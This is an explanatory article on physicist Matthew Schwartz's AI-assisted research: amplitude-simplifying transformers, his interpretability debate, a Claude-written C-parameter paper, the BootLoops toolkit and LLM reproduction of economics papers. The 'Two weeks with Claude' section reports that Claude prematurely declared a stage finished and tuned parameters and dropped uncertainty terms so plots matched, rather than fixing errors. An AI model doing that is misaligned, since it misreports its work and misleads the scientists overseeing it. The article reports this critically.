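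Dersy and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a better conventional program. Their networks handled only one variable and fairly small whole numbers, and the team did not yet consider them powerful enough to be useful in physics.

### From 298 terms to two

The next project got closer to practical use. Cheung, Dersy and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning the Simplicity of Scattering Amplitudes*, worked on the formulas that give the probability of a particle collision. These can be absurdly long. For five gluons, the textbook method produces hundreds of terms even in the simplest approximation, yet in the 1980s Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that they add up to a single term:

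$$A = \frac{\langle ij\rangle^4}{\langle 12\rangle\langle 23\rangle\langle 34\rangle\langle 45\rangle\langle 51\rangle}.$$

Each bracket is a number that depends on the momenta of two gluons, and $i$ and $j$ label the two gluons whose spins point the opposite way from the rest. Physicists have since found deep mathematical structures by studying short formulas like this one.

The group again worked backward, scrambling expressions of up to three terms with as many as three identities. They trained separate transformers for collisions involving four, five and six particles, each on 10 million pairs. With 100 guesses, each network found a correct simpler form at least 98.7 percent of the time. But when they scrambled the five-particle expressions five times, the success rate fell to about 60 percent, and doubling the training data hardly helped.

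So they copied how people simplify long expressions, by looking for a few terms that might combine. They trained another network to place such terms close together on a kind of map. The program picks a cluster, simplifies it with the first network, and repeats until nothing changes.

They tested this method on formulas from real theories. Of the five-gluon formulas with fewer than 50 terms, 97 percent shrank to the single Parke–Taylor term. Above 100 terms, fewer than half did, but the results still averaged about 13 percent of the original length. The most striking case was a formula for a collision of three spinless particles and two gravitons, which the program reduced from 298 terms to two in about half an hour. Cheung and colleagues knew of no earlier publication of the short formula. They add that it is perhaps not so surprising, because a different method of calculation gives reason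 to expect a compact answer.

Neither transformer shows how it reaches an answer, but this does little harm because wrong answers are easy to discard. A computer can put the same numbers into the long and short formulas and compare the results. There is no such check for a network that sorts real jets.

### Should AI be interpretable?

In November 2022, between the two projects on formulas, Schwartz argued in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* that scientists should stop expecting to understand AI. He called the wish to understand it instinctive but short-sighted (Schwartz, 2022). Within three weeks Anna Golubeva, an AI researcher who knew him through IAIFI, replied in *On interpretability in AI* that she "maximally" disagreed (Golubeva, 2022).

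Schwartz begins with size. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a cat's has about 10 trillion. PaLM, a Google language model of the time, had 540 billion parameters, as researchers call a network's adjustable numbers. A few years earlier the largest similar models had 100 million, so Schwartz estimates that they grow about tenfold a year, while the brains of human ancestors took 10 million years to triple. He concludes that language models will reach the human level within a few years and pass it by the end of the decade. On his figures, the number of parameters would match the number of synapses after

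$$\log_{10}\frac{10^{14}}{5.4\times 10^{11}} \approx 2.3 \text{ years},$$

or in early 2025, counting from the essay.

Golubeva replies that a synapse is not equivalent to a parameter. Artificial neurons only loosely resemble real ones, and she recalls a paper that likened a single synapse to a multilayer network. If she is right, the date when the number of parameters matches the number of synapses has little to do with ability.

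She also objects that a model's success depends on its data as well as its size, and says that Schwartz raises the shortage of data without resolving it. He does suggest a solution, which is to have machines generate their own training data, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. His networks for formulas show that synthetic data can work when a computer can check the answers. It is less clear how far this extends to sciences where checking an answer takes an experiment.

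Schwartz asked how long it would be before machines wrote original papers far better than those of human scientists. Golubeva thought they were far from writing even a coherent one. Meta had just released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and it failed when the public tried it. Schwartz later wrote a paper with Claude in two weeks, which shows that Golubeva's objection has not held up.

His argument centers on an example from his own field, identifying top quarks. Physicists traditionally look for signs of a W boson among the top quark's decay products. A neural network trained on simulated jets, with no built-in knowledge of the Standard Model, does significantly better. Physicists then try to explain its success with a few simple measures, but Schwartz says the network always outperforms those measures, and that this advantage is the whole reason to use it. He expects the part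 that people can't explain to keep growing. His own work gives mixed support to the claim that networks always outperform simple measures. In the 2016 study of quark and gluon jets, the network did no better than five simple measures on 200 GeV jets simulated with Herwig.

Golubeva's best example of how an unexplained margin can be dangerous is a model that was trained to classify X-ray images from one laboratory and did poorly on images from another. Investigators found that it relied largely on laboratory markers at the edges of the pictures. Even after they fixed this, its performance varied with the imaging device and the patient's age and ethnicity. Testing the model only on images from the first laboratory would not have revealed the problem. Physicists face a similar risk when they train a network on simulated jets and then use it on real ones.

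Schwartz next argues that symmetries matter to people mainly because they make the laws of physics easier to grasp, much as good notation does. Electromagnetic fields behave the same way whether or not anyone knows about relativity. This is his answer to physicists who would say that a machine that learns a symmetry must understand the physics. In his view, a machine may not need symmetries, and it may use more powerful concepts that no human could understand. He gives no example of such a concept, and Golubeva does not discuss this part of the essay.

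Finally, he criticizes *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022), an article in the same issue of the journal. Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment, and argue that scientists would still want to know how it does so. They borrow a test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a theory if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. By this standard AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, does not directly provide understanding.

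As Schwartz describes their position, a machine that understands something should be able to explain it to a person. He compares this to the saying that you don't understand an idea unless you can explain it to a child. He replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same kind of brain, whereas no one expects to teach calculus to a cat. He argues that people should admire what machines understand, as they admire great athletes, even when they can't follow it. The comparison with the cat works only if machines will be as far beyond people as people are beyond cats, so his argument again depends on the disputed count of synapses.

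Golubeva rejects the evolutionary comparison. AI does not evolve on its own, she writes, and people can expect machines to explain themselves "because we build these machines". JUNIPR supports her argument to some extent, since Schwartz and his coauthors designed it to be readable. But although people design a network's structure and training, the training determines its weights, so people can build a system without understanding it.

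Golubeva first wrote her reply in an internal IAIFI chat where members were discussing the essay, and published it on November 20, 2022. Her post does not include a response from Schwartz.

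## What has he done with AI agents since late 2025, and what does he predict?

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz tried to get Claude to produce a publishable physics paper using only typed instructions. He chose the kind of problem he would give a second-year graduate student, where the method already exists and the adviser can check every step. He reasoned that if AI couldn't handle a project "with training wheels", it certainly couldn't handle an open-ended one.

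### A cliff in the C-parameter

The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. For massless particles with momenta $p_i$ and angles $\theta_{ij}$ between them, it is

$$C = 3\,\frac{\sum_{i<j}|p_i||p_j|\sin^2\theta_{ij}}{\left(\sum_i|p_i|\right)^2}.$$

Two thin jets flying apart give 0, and a perfectly even spray of particles gives 1. Three particles whose momenta cancel must lie in a plane, and they reach at most 3/4, when they have equal energies and fly off 120 degrees apart. Higher values require at least four particles.

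In the simplest approximation, which stops at three particles, the predicted distribution therefore drops off a cliff at $C = 3/4$. Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, gives a formula for the height of the drop, which comes to about 0.14 at LEP's main energy. The next approximation allows a fourth particle but makes matters worse. Just past the edge, it predicts a value that, as a multiple of the cliff's height, is roughly

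$$\frac{\alpha_s}{2\pi}\left(5.7\ln^2 c + 7.8\ln c\right), \qquad c = \tfrac{8}{3}\left(C - \tfrac{3}{4}\right).$$

At $C = 0.754$ this is already about 1.5, and it grows without limit closer to the edge. This is the Sudakov shoulder. Resummation turns the spike into a smooth slope. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber resummed the largest logarithms in 1997. Schwartz, Arindam Bhattacharya and Xiaoyuan Zhang later worked out a fuller method for thrust and heavy jet mass, so Claude had a closely related method to follow.

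### Two weeks with Claude

Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they "failed pitifully". He then limited himself to giving text prompts to Claude Code, the version of Claude that can open files and run programs. He would not edit files himself or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by GPT or Gemini if he had also got it from text prompts.

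The three models each proposed a plan, and Claude broke the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote up each task in a separate file so that it could look up earlier results instead of keeping them all in its context window. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours and needed supervision, because Claude declared the first stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks.

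By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match the simulation instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch.

The worst plot had an uncertainty band. Theorists estimate the error from uncalculated terms by shifting the energy scales assigned to each piece of the calculation and seeing how far the answer moves. Claude left out the shifts for one piece, the hard collision itself, on the grounds that they moved the answer too much. It then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. By then Schwartz had repeatedly asked it to look for mistakes, and it had stopped finding any.

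A revised draft still contained a more serious error in the factorization formula, on which everything else depended. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The result looked natural, and Schwartz also missed the error at first. He needed hours to be sure of the problem, then told Claude in two sentences that it had treated particles inside the jets incorrectly and had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and redid the calculations that followed.

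The paper shows why borrowing the usual jet function would fail. That function measures a jet's total mass, but near the shoulder only momentum out of the plane of the three jets matters, because three jets in a plane have already reached the highest value a plane allows. Claude had made a similar mistake with the low-energy radiation, asserting that its effect grew in proportion to its energy, when the effect depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane.

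Claude also had to be told which standard tests to run on its results. Once Schwartz named one, Claude ran it in about five minutes, where he would expect a student to need two weeks. He also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations. They caught many errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms, so agreement between them didn't guarantee that a calculation was correct.

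The January 7, 2026 version of the paper still seems to be off by a factor of 2 in one place. It has 3/2 in front of the sum over pairs, where the formula above has 3. For three equal momenta 120 degrees apart, that gives 3/8 instead of 3/4. The error is probably harmless, since the three-particle formula that comes next is correct, but it is the kind Schwartz says he kept having to catch.

He is proud of the result, especially the new factorization theorem, and says that other physicists are using it and that a comparison with data is under way. The comparison will be hard because LEP recorded few collisions near the shoulder, the prediction has an uncertainty of 15 to 20 percent, and the calculation leaves out how quarks and gluons turn into ordinary particles.

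Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a coauthor, but the preprint server arXiv doesn't allow it because a model can't take responsibility for a paper. He instead credits Claude with "all calculations" in the paper's statement of contributions, and thanks GPT and Gemini only for "helpful contributions". In *Vibe Physics*, however, he writes that GPT solved the hardest integral and Claude incorporated the solution.

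### Was it ten times faster?

An appendix to Anthropic's *Vibe Physics* lists totals of 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts, about 40 hours of computing for simulations, and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. Most of the messages must have passed between Claude and its own tools, because otherwise Schwartz would have had about four seconds for each.

He says the project sped up his research tenfold. He estimates it would have taken him three to five months (13 to 22 weeks) without AI. He finished in two weeks, which is 6.5 to 11 times faster, so ten is near the top of the range. Measured in hours, the speedup is about 9 to 17 times, assuming he would otherwise have worked on it full time at 40 hours a week. The "usual year" in the essay's summary refers to doing the project with a graduate student, which he estimates would take one to two years.

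All of these figures depend on his guess about a calculation he never did by hand. He picked the problem because he was confident he could solve it, which made Claude's errors easier to find. Someone without his experience could have missed them and finished on day three with a wrong paper.

One criticism is that Schwartz did the real physics by supervising Claude. He chose the question, supplied the method from his own earlier work, knew which tests to apply and found the formula that was wrong. A critic can fairly say that these were the parts that required a physicist. But Claude derived the new jet function itself after a two-sentence hint that contained no mathematics, and few advisers who gave a student such a hint would claim to have done the calculation. Schwartz concedes much of the criticism. He writes that expertise was "essential" for judging Claude's accuracy and that AI isn't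 yet doing science from end to end.

### BootLoops

By March 2026 Schwartz was doing all his research with language models, usually on four or five projects at once. His next large project addressed the trouble he had had in December. *BootLoops* (Schwartz 2026) describes a collection of programs that a language model can run, repair and add to. The model plans a calculation, chooses the programs and reads their output, but the programs compute every number and symbol.

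Because the model never supplies a digit, it can't change one to make a plot look better. But Schwartz's claim that "no result rests on the model's judgment" is too strong. AI wrote the whole package apart from the adapted public programs, and it can still write a faulty program or choose the wrong calculation. Schwartz guards against bugs by planting problems with known answers and checking that the programs find them.

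The toolkit does four kinds of computation:

- **Feynman integrals**, the integrals behind the diagrams with closed loops. The programs propose an exact formula and compare it with a separate numerical calculation, at points that played no part in finding it. The two must agree to at least 30 digits.
- **Bayesian evidence**, the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over whatever the hypothesis leaves open.
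- **Complete searches**, which come with a proof that they missed nothing, or a proof that the thing sought doesn't exist.
- **Ball arithmetic**, which attaches a guaranteed margin of error to every number and carries it through each step.

Schwartz reports exact formulas for thirty Feynman integrals. Fifteen were already known, and his formulas match the published ones. He found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. The matches with published results make the new formulas more believable, as does the 30-digit numerical test, though he notes that numerical agreement isn't a proof.

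He does have a proof for another integral, which describes a random walk on a cubic grid. In 1939 the mathematician G. N. Watson found an exact formula for a walker equally likely to step along any of the three axes. Since then, no one had known whether a similar formula exists when all three rates differ. People had been looking for a product of two standard functions called elliptic integrals, and any such product obeys a differential equation of order four. The programs showed that the simplest equation for the general integral has order five and can't be broken into equations of lower order, so no such formula exists.

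The need for ball arithmetic is easiest to see in a textbook example named after Muller. The sequence starts with 2 and −4. If $a$ and $b$ are the latest two terms, the next one is

$$\frac{3000}{ab} - \frac{1130}{b} + 111.$$

The hundredth term is very close to 6. An ordinary computer program returns 100, because tiny rounding errors grow about seventeenfold at each step, and the output shows no sign of the error. With ball arithmetic, the program either returns digits that are guaranteed correct or reports that it can't guarantee them. Schwartz also proposes using ball arithmetic to check published figures, such as ozone pollution readings close to the legal limit.

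### Finding questions that other fields care about

Schwartz's main argument for BootLoops is that methods from one science often solve problems in another, but few people know both. Bayesian evidence is his best example. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten. A fair coin produces any particular sequence with probability 1/1024. If the coin may have any bias $x$, all equally likely beforehand, the probability is

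$$\int_0^1 x^8(1-x)^2\,dx = \frac{8!\,2!}{11!} = \frac{1}{495}.$$

The data are about 2.1 times as probable under the second hypothesis, which is weak evidence that the coin is biased.

Biologists do the same with family trees. Four species, such as humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, can be related in three ways, ignoring the position of the tree's root. The evidence for each tree is the probability of the observed DNA, averaged over the possible lengths of the tree's five branches. Biologists have estimated such averages by random sampling for thirty years. The average is an integral with the same form as a Feynman integral, with the number of times each DNA pattern occurs replacing the powers in the physics formula. Programs written for particle collisions therefore work on it unchanged, and under the simplest models of mutation they give the answer as an exact fraction.

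Exact fractions can show that two trees are tied, which sampling cannot establish. But the exact method covers only trees of four or five species, and the computation required rises steeply with each added species.

According to the summary of Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science*, many of Claude's links to other fields were correct but "scientifically unremarkable at first", and he needed specialists to steer the work toward questions their fields cared about. In ecology, for example, Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory gives the probability of finding a certain mix of species in a patch of forest. Ecologists usually approximate this probability by simulation, but it obeys an exact rule, which made it an obvious target for the toolkit. The ecologist James O'Dwyer redirected the question for the forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama.

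According to DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), Schwartz took on 36 problems in 18 fields in three months. The BootLoops paper cites 17 companion papers, on subjects from string theory to Medicare's star ratings and the Voynich manuscript, an undeciphered medieval book. In March, asked why he wasn't writing a paper every two weeks, he had said he saw no reason to and predicted that AI would lead scientists to "quality, not quantity". The C-parameter paper took 50 to 60 hours of oversight. At that rate, 17 papers would take 850 to 1,020 hours, so he has probably come to rely much more on automatic checks and on his coauthors.

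### Rerunning economics

Schwartz has also used language models to analyze other people's published work. Several leading economics journals require authors to post their data and code so that anyone can repeat the analysis. Schwartz and the economists Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Jesse Shapiro of Harvard ran 4,452 of these data and code packages, from five top journals, through a procedure led by a language model (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, 2026).

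The procedure flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles, or 78 percent. A discrepancy is a mismatch between the rerun calculation and the published findings, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the article is wrong. The error may be in an appendix, or the procedure may be at fault, since Schwartz and colleagues use the reruns partly to check whether the model has understood the original code. They were still correcting the procedure when they released these figures, and the appendices were less complete than the articles.

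Their sensitivity test is easier to interpret. For 1,908 articles, they checked how the results changed when one unit of data was removed. In 963 of them, about half, this changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent. A change that large may matter little when the estimate is close to zero, but a reader would still want to know which results depend so heavily on one observation.

The procedure also made calculations more than ten times faster in 496 articles, with similar or better accuracy. Some gains came from ordinary good programming and others from better mathematics. In 923 articles, it developed a further analysis consistent with the original authors' aims and assumptions. These results fit Schwartz's argument for BootLoops well, because few economists are also expert programmers and numerical analysts.

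### His ties to Anthropic

Schwartz did the economics study as a contractor for Anthropic, according to its title page. Anthropic also paid for BootLoops, though Schwartz writes that it is not an official Anthropic project and that the company doesn't endorse the results. Both papers list Harvard as his only affiliation. The C-parameter paper lists only US government funding, from the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

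Anthropic also published both of his essays about working with Claude, so he and the company each have an interest in the other's success. This is a reason for caution about his more sweeping claims, such as the tenfold speedup. It matters less for his account of Claude's failures, which is detailed and unflattering. BootLoops is open source, so anyone can inspect it, and it works with other companies' models.

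### What he expects next

Schwartz compares AI to students at different stages of graduate school. He thinks language models reached the level of a first-year student around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any Harvard class, and of a second-year student by December. "By blunt extrapolation", he expects them to match a new PhD or a postdoc around March 2027. The forecast is based on only his own impressions of the models in August and December 2025, which imply that they gain a year of graduate training every four months. At that rate, they would gain almost four more years by March 2027, about enough to finish a doctorate.

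So far his prediction looks cautious, at least for solving problems. In the summer of 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his old field that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed too big to carry out. Von Hippel (2026) reports in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that Claude did it within a month, computing an amplitude to nine loops in a simplified relative of QCD.

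However, a person chose the nine-loop problem, so the calculation doesn't test whether AI can choose problems well. Schwartz thinks it falls short there. He calls language models "profoundly creative" but says they lack taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them. His experience with BootLoops does test taste, and in October 2026 he still needed specialists to tell which of Claude's connections were interesting.

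He has also presented his views to physicists in a talk to the American Physical Society in March 2026 and in an Aspen lecture titled "10,000 Einsteins". He advises students to pay for a $20 subscription and learn what the models do well and badly, instead of giving up the first time a model makes up an answer. He steers those who want a career in science toward experiments. He argues that no amount of computing can reveal what is inside a particular human cell, and that a robot hand that can tighten a bolt by feel inside a cramped vacuum chamber would be extremely hard to build. He expects AI to outperform people in every domain in about ten years. He thinks theoretical physics might then survive as something like music theory or French literature, which people study because they enjoy thinking that way.
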